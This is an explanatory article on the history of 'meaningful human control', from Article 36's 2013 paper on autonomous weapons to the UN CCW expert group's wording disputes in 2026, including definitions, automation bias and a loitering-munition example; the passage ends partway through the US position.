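# Meaningful human control: from autonomous weapons talks to civilian AI rules

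## Background: autonomous weapons, human oversight and how to tell borrowing from coincidence

Meaningful human control is the demand that a person's control over a machine's action be real and not nominal. Article 36, a British disarmament group, put the phrase into circulation in 2013 when it called for such control over individual attacks with weapons. The same words, or similar ones, now appear in AI ethics statements, data protection guidance, law on the oversight of AI systems and international declarations on advanced AI. Their drafters may have taken the idea from the weapons debate, or they may have reached it independently, because the worry that a machine will in effect decide while a person approves without scrutiny arises wherever people hand decisions to machines.

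### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, explains these terms in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). To "engage" a target means to apply force to it. "Without human intervention" means that after a person activates the weapon, it strikes when its sensor readings of such things as heat, shape or movement match a generalised target profile, for instance the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The user does not choose the particular person or object that triggers the strike, and will probably not know beforehand exactly when and where the strike will happen.

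A remotely piloted drone differs because its operator picks the target and decides to fire, even if the operator is far from the battlefield and software helps with the flying. Autonomy in other functions does not change that. The ICRC excludes weapons that only navigate by themselves or lock on to a target that a person has already chosen, as well as computer tools that advise commanders. It includes mines, which need no artificial intelligence, and certain defensive guns already in service. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, likewise treat autonomy as a property of separate functions. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun uses motion detectors to find targets by itself but does not move or trigger by itself. Some precision-guided munitions travel and trigger on their own, but a person chooses the target.

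Some weapons fall between the two. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) recounts a New York Times investigation of a Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July. Human operators reportedly directed the drone towards the station, and software on board then appears to have selected the target, which investigators believe was a set of propane tanks.

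In September 2026, states discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations agreed on a working description based on what a system can do. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that neither the designers' purpose nor the system's primary function matters. He also explained that a weapon sent against a group comes within the description if personnel have specified only a category of target and the system works out which members to strike. If they have identified a particular enemy formation, they have determined the targets themselves.

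### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

States hold these discussions under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes a framework convention that contains the general provisions and annexed protocols that contain the prohibitions and restrictions. The five protocols so far cover subjects that include mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and the parties can negotiate more. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* lists 128 parties. The parties began to discuss autonomous weapons in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts has continued the work since 2017.

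The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal that every other country accepts. In *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (2025), Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States in particular of repeatedly using this rule to block treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch campaigns for such a treaty, so this is one side's account of who is to blame, but nobody disputes how the consensus rule works. One country can even prevent a formal meeting. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, reported that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for that November's annual meeting only if the other parties restricted observers' participation. The parties met informally instead. A few weeks later the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution, adopted one on autonomous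 weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among the three.

Consensus also lets a government bargain over each paragraph of a text, because it can refuse the whole. After the expert group adopted its report in September 2026, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A phrase may therefore be missing from a CCW document because of one or two governments, so its absence is poor evidence of what the rest wanted.

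The practice has a weaker legal basis than its effects suggest. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, points out that the relevant article of the rules of procedure specifies no voting method, and that the UN Office of Legal Affairs stated in 1995 that the conference was free to choose a different one.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons, as the CCW parties reaffirmed in 2019. Three of its rules come up constantly in the debate. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy radar beside a village. Under the rule of distinction, she may aim at the radar, a military objective, but not at the villagers or their houses. The rule of proportionality forbids the attack if she expects it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military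 advantage. The rule of precautions requires her to do what is feasible to spare civilians, such as checking that the object is a radar, choosing an hour when the road is empty, and calling off the attack if a bus pulls up.

With a piloted drone, she can keep making these judgements until the moment of firing. With an autonomous weapon, the ICRC argues, she has to make them when she activates it, for every strike it might carry out over the area and period in which it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings, above all on the type of target. A radar is a comparatively easy case because it is military by nature and will still be military an hour later, whereas a person's status can change within seconds. A soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder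 a weapon and shoot.

The argument depends on the premise that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, not when it picks its target, which the ICRC acknowledges is contested. Russia also rejects the conclusion. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting for the 2026 review conference that existing law applies in full and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. In the same speech he called human control over these weapons an important element of compliance with the law and said states should decide for themselves what form it takes, so supporting "human control" does not commit a government to much.

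### Positions in the loop, and automation bias

Discussions of control often refer to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A human in the loop approves each action. A human on the loop supervises while the system acts and can intervene. A human in command decides whether and how to use the system, and may do so months earlier and elsewhere. The civilian legal term "human oversight" largely overlaps with these ideas. It means that people monitor an AI system and can intervene, override it or stop it.

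The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons in service today have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop". It also reports that the user of a ship's or vehicle's defensive system can cancel or suspend an attack. But labels like "on the loop" are not agreed legal categories, as Outlook India notes. The real degree of control depends on the design of the system, how its users deploy it and whether the operator has a realistic chance to intervene before it strikes, which half a second does not allow.

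Even with enough time, a person may defer to a machine's output when other information suggests that it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. A person can therefore have the formal power to refuse and hardly ever use it. The result is token involvement, in which someone approves what the machine proposes out of habit or without the information, time or authority to change it. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a military example from a US delegation to the expert group, which said that an operator might have meaningful control over every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little or no judgement if he is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes it recommends.

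The delegation's remark was an argument, not an experimental result. The United States prefers the word "judgement" to "control" because control can suggest a weapon that depends on constant human input. In the American view, people can exercise judgement earlier, when they design a weapon, test it and train its users. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The disagreement is about more than wording. An approval at the moment of firing may be meaningless, as the delegation said, but careful judgement at the design stage may leave nobody able to stop a particular strike that goes wrong. Firlej and Taeihagh found that the directive does not rely on design alone. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as the operator intended should break it off or request further human input.

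### Four questions to put to any rule on human control

So many different arrangements are called human control that the name alone is not enough to compare rules. The comparison depends mostly on four questions: what must be controlled, who must control it, what standard the control must meet, and what happens if it is missing?

The ICRC's position on opaque weapons answers all four questions. The user must have control over the weapon's effects, and so, earlier, must whoever reviews the weapon's legality. The standard is that they can understand, predict and explain what the system will do. If they cannot, the ICRC holds that the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and that humanitarian law already prohibits it. The US directive answers the same questions differently. It concerns the use of force, and it names commanders and operators. Its standard is an "appropriate" level of judgement,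 which leaves the level open. As for the consequence, the directive is a Department of Defense policy and does not apply to other states or to every part of the US government.

Civilian rules can differ just as much. The thing being controlled might be a single loan decision or an AI system over its whole working life. The person in control might be a trained reviewer or simply whoever is at the desk. Two texts can share the word "meaningful" and differ on all four answers, while two others impose nearly the same duty in different words. This matters a good deal when tracing the idea's history, because drafters can borrow either the phrase or the requirement without the other.

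### Four grades of evidence for borrowing

The best evidence that one debate drew on another is an explicit citation, in which the drafters name their source or say where they looked. The clearest example among the weapons papers runs from the civilian side to the military one. The ICRC (2019) reported that it had convened experts in autonomy, AI and robotics in June 2018 and had drawn on experience with civilian autonomous systems to work out how people could keep control over weapons. Borrowing has therefore not all gone from military to civilian, and a resemblance between a civilian text and a military one does not by itself show which came first.

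The next grade of evidence is that the same people took part in both debates. Someone who worked on the weapons talks and later sat on the committee that wrote an AI guideline could easily have brought the idea along. But that person may have said nothing about it, or the committee may have had the idea already. The contact must also have come before the text was written. The UNODA programme for the expert group's session of September 2026 lists a side event that compared the EU AI Act with South Korea's framework law on AI to find lessons for the weapons talks. The speakers included representatives of Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition. This is clear contact between the two fields, but it came two years after the EU adopted the Act, so it cannot explain the Act's wording.

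Shared wording without a citation is still weaker evidence of borrowing, and how much it counts depends on how unusual the words are. "Human control" is ordinary English, but "meaningful human control" is distinctive enough that its use after 2013 gives some reason to suspect borrowing. "Meaningful" on its own gives much less, since anyone who wants to rule out an empty formality may use it. The idea is also older than the phrase, even within the military. Firlej and Taeihagh describe the US directive of 2012 as arguably the first official reference to human control. It appeared a year before Article 36's phrase and used "judgment" instead of "control".

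Independent development is at the bottom of the scale. It covers cases where the record points to some other origin or where the problem itself is enough to explain the rule. Several US states have written safety drivers into their laws on automated vehicles, and legislators could have thought of this without following the arms control talks in Geneva. European data law limited automated decisions decades before 2013, so not every civilian oversight rule descends from the weapons talks. The adjective attached to a rule can still have a different origin from the rule itself, because officials may explain a provision much older than the weapons debate in words that the debate made familiar.

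## How Article 36 put the phrase into circulation in 2013

On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be under human control". Hansard's *Armed Forces* (2013) records that he had just distinguished automatic systems from fully autonomous ones. An automatic system reacts to a few stimuli in the same way each time, like a gearbox that changes gear at a certain speed. A fully autonomous system uses artificial intelligence to make high-level decisions from complex inputs, and its users may not be able to predict the result in detail.

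Ministers gave other assurances that month. In a written answer, Astor said no planned offensive system would be able to attack targets without a person in the command decision-making process. Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, said existing humanitarian law was enough to regulate autonomous weapons, so the government had no plans to call for a ban. In April, Article 36 collected these statements in *Killer Robots* (2013) and asked what they committed the government to.

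Article 36 welcomed the promise of human control but compared it with a doctrine note that the Ministry of Defence had issued in 2011. The note described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who may then authorise an attack. Letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without authorisation, would be "only a small technical step", according to the note. It described this as "entirely legal", provided that the controlling system had appropriately assessed the principles of humanitarian law and satisfied the rules of engagement. The note predicted difficulty with distinction and proportionality, which call for judgement in ambiguous cases, but said that some autonomous operation was probably already achievable where targets were easy to tell apart and there was little clutter around them.

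The promise and the note do not strictly contradict each other, since a government may renounce something the law allows. But Article 36 found the policy confused, and it traced the confusion to the words "human control". Nobody envisages a fully autonomous weapon that has no parameters set by a person, so a government that counted setting parameters as control could keep its promise and still field almost any autonomous weapon.

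### A positive obligation over individual attacks

Article 36 had already called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. A year later it placed the ban within a wider demand, that international law should oblige states to keep individual attacks under meaningful human control. It also listed what this would require at a minimum:

- **Information.** The operator and the planners need to know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the reason why a particular object has come up as a target, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that place.
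- **Action.** A person must start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects. But it argued that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need their own timely assessment of the target, the surroundings and the expected effects.

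Under the proposal, operators and planners would have to control each individual attack, and a treaty would prohibit weapons that made this impossible. The proposal is less clear about what counts as meaningful control. Article 36 faulted the ministry for giving no guidance on how to define a weapon's target indicators or area of use, but gave none itself. It treated a robust definition of meaningful human control as work still to be done.

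Article 36 challenged Burt's view that existing law was enough. If the government thought the law already ruled out fully autonomous weapons, Article 36 argued, it should say so and support a treaty that made this explicit. If it thought the law allowed them, then the law did not secure what ministers had promised, which was a further reason to change it. This argument is hard to evade because the ministry itself, in its doctrine note, had read existing law as permitting attacks that no person authorises.

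Article 36 also had a more philosophical objection to the ministry's description of distinction and proportionality as problems that are difficult for a machine to "solve". Nobody can say exactly where expected civilian harm becomes excessive. Lawyers and governments disagree about it, and commanders have to make a moral judgement each time. Article 36 held that the law gets its force from people who choose to comply when they could have done otherwise, so better software would not remove the objection. Someone who cares mainly about how many civilians die could reject this argument and would want to know how the software performs.

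### From one paper to a campaign slogan

Human Rights Watch had argued for a ban in *Losing Humanity* (2012). *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) cites it for the view that robots could never meet the law's requirements and that, even if they could, nobody should give them the power to decide who lives and dies. Christof Heyns, an independent expert who reported to the UN Human Rights Council, asked for less than a ban, calling on states to adopt national moratoria and on the UN to convene a high-level panel to work out a policy.

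Heyns noted that Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon both defined these weapons by the lack of further human intervention after activation, but he saw that this test could mislead. A supervisor may have the power to override a robot, but the robot may decide in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor cannot practically access. People are then "de facto out of the loop", he wrote, and the machine is in effect fully autonomous. His report is dated 9 April 2013, the same month Article 36 published much the same worry about nominal control.

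The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots marked its launch with a briefing in the British Parliament on 23 April. Article 36 was a founder and sat on the steering committee, and its staff also belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group formed to promote a ban. This overlap made it easy for the wording to spread. In a campaign release that May, Peter Asaro of the robot arms control committee warned of weapons that would choose and fire on targets "without meaningful human supervision or control". The campaign used the same words in its statement to the Human Rights Council, according to its *Consensus*. An account of the session by the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) uses the exact phrase, saying the campaign believed that there must be no weapons without meaningful human control.

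By 2016 the phrase had entered the definition of fully autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) defines them as weapons that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". An observer could, at least in principle, apply the older definition by watching whether anyone intervened after activation, but applying the newer one requires first deciding how much control is enough.

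### What ministers said in June

The House of Commons debated the subject late on 17 June 2013. Nia Griffith, a Labour MP who had sent Burt her speech in advance, quoted Astor's promise and asked for clarification (Hansard, 2013). Burt repeated the promise and called human control "an absolute guarantee of human oversight and authority and of accountability for weapons usage". When asked what level of control was sufficient, he said that British forces would always confirm that a target was lawful, and he promised "an appropriate level of command authority and control" over its selection.

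Paul Flynn, another Labour MP, pressed Burt on how a naval weapon that works entirely automatically once someone has set its parameters differed from a fully autonomous weapon. Burt answered that setting the parameters "is the human element". Article 36 had said two months earlier that this alone was clearly not sufficient.

Burt's example was a ship defending itself against incoming missiles, where nobody could press a button for every shot, and he distinguished such automatic systems from the weapons that worried Griffith. But he offered no test for when parameters stop being enough, and one is needed because a weapon that searches for targets across a whole province has parameters too. He also declined to turn the government's policy into a moratorium and reserved the right to develop and use technology as it evolved, within international law.

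Nobody in the debate said "meaningful human control"; the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots added the word "meaningful" afterwards. Its *United Kingdom debating killer robots* describes the government's statements as commitments to keep robotic weapons "always under meaningful human control", which is more than ministers had promised. The ministry itself took up the phrase in November 2014, when Astor called it "an emergent concept" in a written answer that Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons* (2014) reproduces. Article 36's *Roundtable meeting ahead of the CCW meeting on 'lethal autonomous weapons systems'* (2015) quotes him as also saying that Britain was working with interested parties to define it. Heyns had adopted the phrase too, and hoped to set out some of its elements in his next report to the General Assembly, according to the University of Pretoria's *Prof Christof Heyns placed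 the issue of autonomous weapon systems*.

### Two premises and an adjective

The 2013 paper does not set out its reasoning in steps. Article 36 (2016) did so three years later, in a background paper by its managing partner, Richard Moyes:

1. A machine that applies force without any human control whatsoever is broadly considered unacceptable.
2. A person who simply presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, without cognitive clarity or awareness, is not exercising control in a substantive sense.
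3. So some human control is necessary, and it must be substantial. "Meaningful" is the name for that threshold.

The opening premise appeals to agreement without arguing for it. Heyns had supplied an argument. He granted that robots would not act out of revenge or panic, and that they might hold their fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. But he wrote that even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on balance, one would still have to ask whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill. If it is, no level of technical competence could justify such weapons. This argument rests on the belief that a human must decide to use lethal force and bear the moral burden of each death. Heyns also reported the opposite view, that such weapons could make war more humane if kept within proper bounds. People who hold that view may not accept the premise.

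Taken alone, though, the premise excludes very little. Somebody builds, programs and activates every weapon, so hardly any weapon operates with no human control *whatsoever*. The premise about the button adds that it is not enough for a person to be present, have the authority to decide and perform the decisive act. The American delegation that spoke of an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" relied on the same observation, but used it to argue for the word "judgement".

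If pressing the button on cue is not really control, then "human control" already excludes it and "meaningful" adds nothing to the meaning. Roff and Moyes (2016) more or less accept this in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, where they often use "human control" and "meaningful human control" as synonyms. In practice, though, the adjective stops a government from relying on a weak sense of "control", as Burt had done when he pointed to the setting of parameters.

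Neither premise establishes how high the threshold is, and critics called the word vague. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" and "necessary" would all leave the same question open. It preferred "meaningful" because the word is general, whereas "appropriate" (the adjective in the US formula) depends on context and "effective" concerns outcomes. It also liked that the word suggests human meaning rather than something administrative or technical. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), contains a better defence, which is that humanitarian law already uses terms such as "unnecessary suffering" without defining them. This shows that a rule can work with an undefined term, but not that states would agree on how to apply this one.

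### The elements Roff and Moyes added

Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, worked with Moyes on what meaningful human control should consist of. The work was funded by the Future of Life Institute, which is concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, including AI. Roff and Moyes expanded the 2013 list of elements, and most of the additions concern the machine.

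- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The system should behave as expected within known limits and fail without catastrophe, and its users should be able to find out why it acted as it did. Designers should have practical users in mind, "not an ideal user in a lab".
- **Accurate information.** Users need to understand the outcome they are seeking, the technology, and the context in which it will operate.
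- **Timely human action and a potential for timely intervention.** A person must activate the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant, and there must be some way to intervene afterwards.
- **Accountability to a certain standard.** Particular people must be responsible, and must know beforehand that they will face consequences. Responsibility also extends to the organisations that produce the system.

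Roff and Moyes treat these as factors that raise or lower the degree of control, at stages running from design and training through the attack to the investigation afterwards. But good design cannot make up for a missing decision at the point of attack. An order from a general at strategic headquarters does not count as control over each strike, because someone has to apply legal judgement at the tactical level, where the attack takes place.

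For systems that run faster than people can react, Roff and Moyes accept intervention "by either another system, process, or human", a weaker requirement than the phrase "meaningful human control" suggests. An automatic cut-off could satisfy this part of the test. Whether anyone still had meaningful control would then depend on what people knew and decided before launch.

According to UNIDIR, the analyst Paul Scharre observed that many uncontroversial weapons already in use would fail one set of minimum standards for meaningful control proposed in May 2014. This could mean that the standards were too strict, or that armies have long accepted less control than people assume. For Roff and Moyes, how far current practice should shape future expectations is one of the questions for negotiation, and where to draw the line is a political choice.

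### Control over what?

Article 36 always specified "individual attacks". By 2014 other people were dropping those words, and UNIDIR warned that without them "meaningful human control" could refer to control over the weapon system, over its critical functions (acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets) or over each attack. UNIDIR thought any of these could be valid but that speakers had to say which they meant.

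Article 36 based its answer on the structure of humanitarian law. The rules on precautions apply to each attack and address "those who plan or decide upon" it, meaning people. Article 36 therefore concluded that a machine may not proceed from one attack to the next unless a person has made a legal judgement about each.

The weakness is that the law does not fix the size of an attack, which may involve many strikes on many objects. Article 36 saw this as the main danger, because militaries with autonomous weapons might call a whole day's operation "an attack" and make one broad legal assessment where they now make twenty. It wanted the requirement of meaningful control to keep each attack small. But it admitted that existing law gives no cut-off, and its own elements of meaningful control do not supply one.

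### The same munition for ten minutes and for a day

Much depends on what the human controls. In a hypothetical case, a commander has a loitering munition, an aircraft that circles until its sensor detects a certain type of radar and then dives into it. Such weapons exist, and UNIDIR names Israel's Harpy as a weapon that operates without human approval of the specific target.

Suppose she first sends it over a square three kilometres on each side, for ten minutes. Pictures taken an hour earlier show one enemy radar on a bare hill and no houses nearby. The next week she launches an identical munition over a square a hundred kilometres on each side, for 24 hours. The area is about 1,100 times as large and the time 144 times as long, which multiply to 160,000. That gives an idea of how much more can happen that she has not foreseen, though it does not measure her loss of control. The larger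 square contains towns she has no recent pictures of. During the night the enemy may park a radar beside a clinic, or her own side may agree to a ceasefire.

The software is equally reliable both times and she presses the same button, but only on the small square can she say which radar the munition will hit and what stands around it. On the large square she knows just the type of object. Article 36 argues in general terms that, when environments are equally complex, a larger area and a longer time necessarily reduce predictability and therefore control. It allows that a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small piece of land. A radio link to recall the munition would restore some control on the large square, provided that somebody told her about the clinic in time.

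The three possible objects of control give three different results:

| What people must control | Small square, ten minutes | Large square, one day |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon system | Controlled: she decides whether, where and for how long to use it | Controlled in the same way |
| Its critical functions | Not controlled: the software selects the target and strikes | Not controlled, for the same reason |
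| The individual attack | Probably controlled: she has judged a known target in known surroundings | Probably not: she cannot assess the strike that will occur |

This is a strict reading of "critical functions", and a looser one might count her choice of the small square as selecting the target. Even so, only a rule about attacks directly addresses the difference between the two missions. It is also the hardest rule to apply, because somebody must decide at what point between ten minutes and a day control is lost. A fixed time limit would be simpler, but UNIDIR asked whether systems might reactivate themselves whenever the limit expired. With a ten-minute limit, 143 automatic renewals would recreate the day-long mission. Article 36's rule would require a person to make a fresh judgement before any renewal that began a new attack.

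### Who coined it

Article 36 says that it coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", and UNIDIR credits it with the shorter "meaningful human control", citing the April 2013 paper. UNIDIR's account is not fully independent of Article 36's, because Moyes took part in the expert meeting that UNIDIR held on the subject in May 2014. The term "human control" is older. UNIDIR traces it to a 2010 statement by experts whom the robot arms control committee convened in Berlin, and to the 2012 US directive, which uses it in defining semi-autonomous weapons. Someone may also have used "meaningful human control" before 2013, in weapons policy or another field, without starting a debate.

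Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, write that meaningful human control "lacks a single definitive originator" and grew out of the debates over autonomous weapons. They then say that Article 36 introduced the term in 2013. Elsewhere in the same chapter, they credit the concept to Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft whose work they date to 2018. The first two statements are compatible if the phrase is separated from the idea, since several people were already worrying about nominal control when Article 36 introduced the phrase. The Delft philosophers contributed a philosophical theory of the concept, but they cannot have introduced it, because diplomats had been discussing it since 2014.

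## What the UN weapons talks did with the phrase, 2014 to 2026

When the CCW parties agreed in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons, their mandate referred to "emerging technologies" and did not mention human control. They asked the chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. Because the meetings were informal, delegations could try out the phrase "meaningful human control", which nobody had defined, without committing their governments to anything. The Group of Governmental Experts then took over.

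Campaigners argued that the phrase filled a gap in the law. In its 2016 paper, Human Rights Watch wrote that people can read body language because they identify with other people and can gauge their intentions. It argued that meaningful human control would guarantee that this perception informs each decision to use lethal force. The paper also invoked the Martens Clause, an old provision of humanitarian law that protects people under the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience when no treaty covers a case. States later included the clause in their draft text, but not the phrase "meaningful human control".

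Nor does the phrase appear in the eleven guiding principles of 2019, which speak of human responsibility and "human-machine interaction". The expert group's report of that year did record agreement on some things that people must do, and the US delegation cited three of its paragraphs in September 2026, according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026). People must apply distinction, proportionality and precautions through a responsible chain of command and control. They should consider the risk of civilian casualties. They may also need to intervene in the weapon's operation, as far as that is feasible. (The United Nations produces these transcripts by automatic speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so their exact wording calls for some caution. They print LAWS, the delegates' abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapons systems, as "laws".)

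By 2021 "meaningful human control" had become a common term for what a treaty should achieve. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, wrote that a clear majority of states had consistently called for new law to ensure it. The Sixth Review Conference that year agreed only to "intensify" the work, which the ICRC called a missed opportunity.

In 2023 the parties gave the group a more precise task, to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty or something weaker. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), Stop Killer Robots complained that the group had to adopt its report by consensus, would meet for ten days a year and would not report until 2026.

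### The chair's rolling text

Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the group for those three years. During its second session in 2024 he proposed a rolling text, a draft that the chair revises as delegations respond. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists a version dated 26 November 2024 and a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the expression that ended up where campaigners had wanted "meaningful human control".

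The phrase "human judgment and control" seems to combine two older formulas, the US directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the campaign's "human control". Belgium's delegate said in September 2026 that the phrase was "already a compromise from the starting position of many delegations", including Belgium's, which had advocated meaningful human control.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, gives judgement and control a purpose. They are needed to ensure that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. States "should" ensure them through measures that include these:

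- They operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and commanders have due regard for ethical considerations.
- Those responsible for using it can adequately anticipate and control its effects. To that end they limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake by itself.
- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, for instance by learning during the mission.
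- People can deactivate it in time, or it has a mechanism to destroy or deactivate itself.
- It operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Under other passages, which deal with token involvement, states should take measures against automation bias, give operators interfaces they can understand, and train them in what the weapon can and cannot do. In 2013 the British minister Alistair Burt had told the Commons that setting a weapon's parameters "is the human element". Under the rolling text, a weapon whose operator has set the target parameters still counts as an autonomous weapon, so all these measures apply to it.

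The group had reached consensus on this version only "provisionally", on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". By the summer of 2026, the main formula no longer included the adjective. In September, China asked the chair to restore the wording "human judgment and control", without the adjective. Context had moved to a separate paragraph on the factors that people should consider.

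### "Control and human judgement"

At the last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". Delegations spent a whole afternoon on the proposal. Readers naturally take "human" to describe both nouns in the original phrase, but it describes only "judgement" in the new one. The change would also break up an expression that had begun to sound like a legal term.

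Israel supported the change. Its delegate said that the older pairing, presented as a single concept, could suggest "a form of ongoing human control" over the weapon while it operates, though he granted that other readings were possible. In Israel's view, people may exercise judgement when they design the system, set its parameters, plan the mission and activate it, and nobody then has to supervise it continuously.

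The United Kingdom had a different reason. When Portugal said that control must be inherently human, the British delegate replied that control by people is just one part of what compliance may require. Armed forces also govern their equipment, through testing, maintenance and technical limits. She argued that a human must make the judgements the law calls for, and that various kinds of controls then put those judgements into effect. For example, a geographic limit in the software can be based on a human judgement about where civilians live.

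Pakistan's delegate thought the new word order was dangerous for this reason. People set the area, the duration and the target profile, the delegate argued, and if the text attaches "human" only to judgement, someone may conclude that "a machine could control itself". A remark by Finland's delegate later that afternoon showed that the worry was plausible. Every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can call off the attack, the Finnish delegate said, but with autonomous weapons "onboard intelligence and self-control of the system can abort the attack". That may be a useful safety feature, but it is hardly what anyone meant by human control.

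Pakistan and Sri Lanka also wanted judgement to come first in the text because a commander first works out what the law requires and then uses control to carry it out. Japan agreed that this was the sequence in practice but still supported the reversal. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, asked that the text link the word "human" to both "judgement" and "control".

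Many delegations that disliked the new order were willing to accept it if the sentence after it was satisfactory. Norway's delegate called "human judgment and control" "already a major concession" but was prepared to give it up. Belgium, Bulgaria and Colombia were also ready to compromise, and they focused on what the next sentence would require.

### What a person must be able to do after launch

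The chair's next sentence allowed people to exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that the use would comply with humanitarian law. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Israel wanted to delete the requirement to make this determination. Its delegate argued that humanitarian law requires a lawful outcome, not a particular way of deciding.

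Take the commander who sends out a loitering munition for 24 hours. Before launch she studies the area and concludes in good faith that the likely strikes will be lawful. Two hours later a report reaches her that the enemy has moved a radar next to a clinic. The three versions treat her differently:

- Under Israel's wording, what matters is whether the weapon's use complies with the law. No person has to have made a determination about this particular use.
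- Under the chair's wording, she had to make a determination, and she made it before launch. Pakistan's delegate objected that a state could satisfy the paragraph this way "whatever capacity it did or did not have" to restrain the weapon afterwards.
- Under Ireland's wording, she must still be able to act on her judgement, for instance by recalling the munition or excluding the clinic's surroundings.

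Singapore doubted that the Irish version was feasible. Its delegate described an air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, when no human would have the cognitive ability to intervene meaningfully. To the delegate, a duty to keep control throughout the operation seemed to contradict autonomy.

Norway answered that the wording did not demand constant control. When the law requires a person to make a judgement, that person must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. The Norwegian delegate had in mind the duty of constant care in the law on attacks, which requires people to reassess when circumstances change. On this reading, the commander needs a way to reach her munition in the second hour, but the crew of an air defence gun need not be able to stop each shot. This distinction seems workable, though somebody must decide in advance which missions are long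 enough for circumstances to change.

The Red Cross made Singapore's example much less of a problem by changing what people have to control. Its delegate said that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. They must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. A warship's crew may be unable to veto a shot at an incoming missile, yet still control the effects well enough if the gun fires only at fast objects on a collision course, over open water, and someone switches it off when a ferry comes near. The crew would not have that control if the same gun were used on the same settings beside an airport.

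This keeps Article 36's requirement of human control over each individual attack but drops any requirement that a person operate the machine. It also explains why the Red Cross gave the listed measures so much weight. Its delegate described rules that first exclude the systems that are hardest to control and then restrict the others. The delegate said that all the measures were required, even if the details varied, and that states could not present them as optional "lest they become meaningless". The list sets no maximum area or time, so the Red Cross considered it already a bare minimum.

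### The American formula, and the Russian and Chinese positions

The American preference for "judgement" goes back to Directive 3000.09, a 2012 Pentagon policy. The policy does not set a fixed level of judgement, so a commander could meet the standard for one weapon through careful planning, while another weapon would need someone watching a screen.

In September 2026 the US delegation said that three measures are always necessary under the existing rules on attacks: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the anticipated effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. Feasibility affects how thorough an assessment can be, but a commander with little time must still make one. The delegation also found one passage of the chair's draft too weak. The draft asked that those responsible "can" limit the weapon's effects, and the American delegate replied that complying with the law requires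 people to actually limit them, not just be able to.

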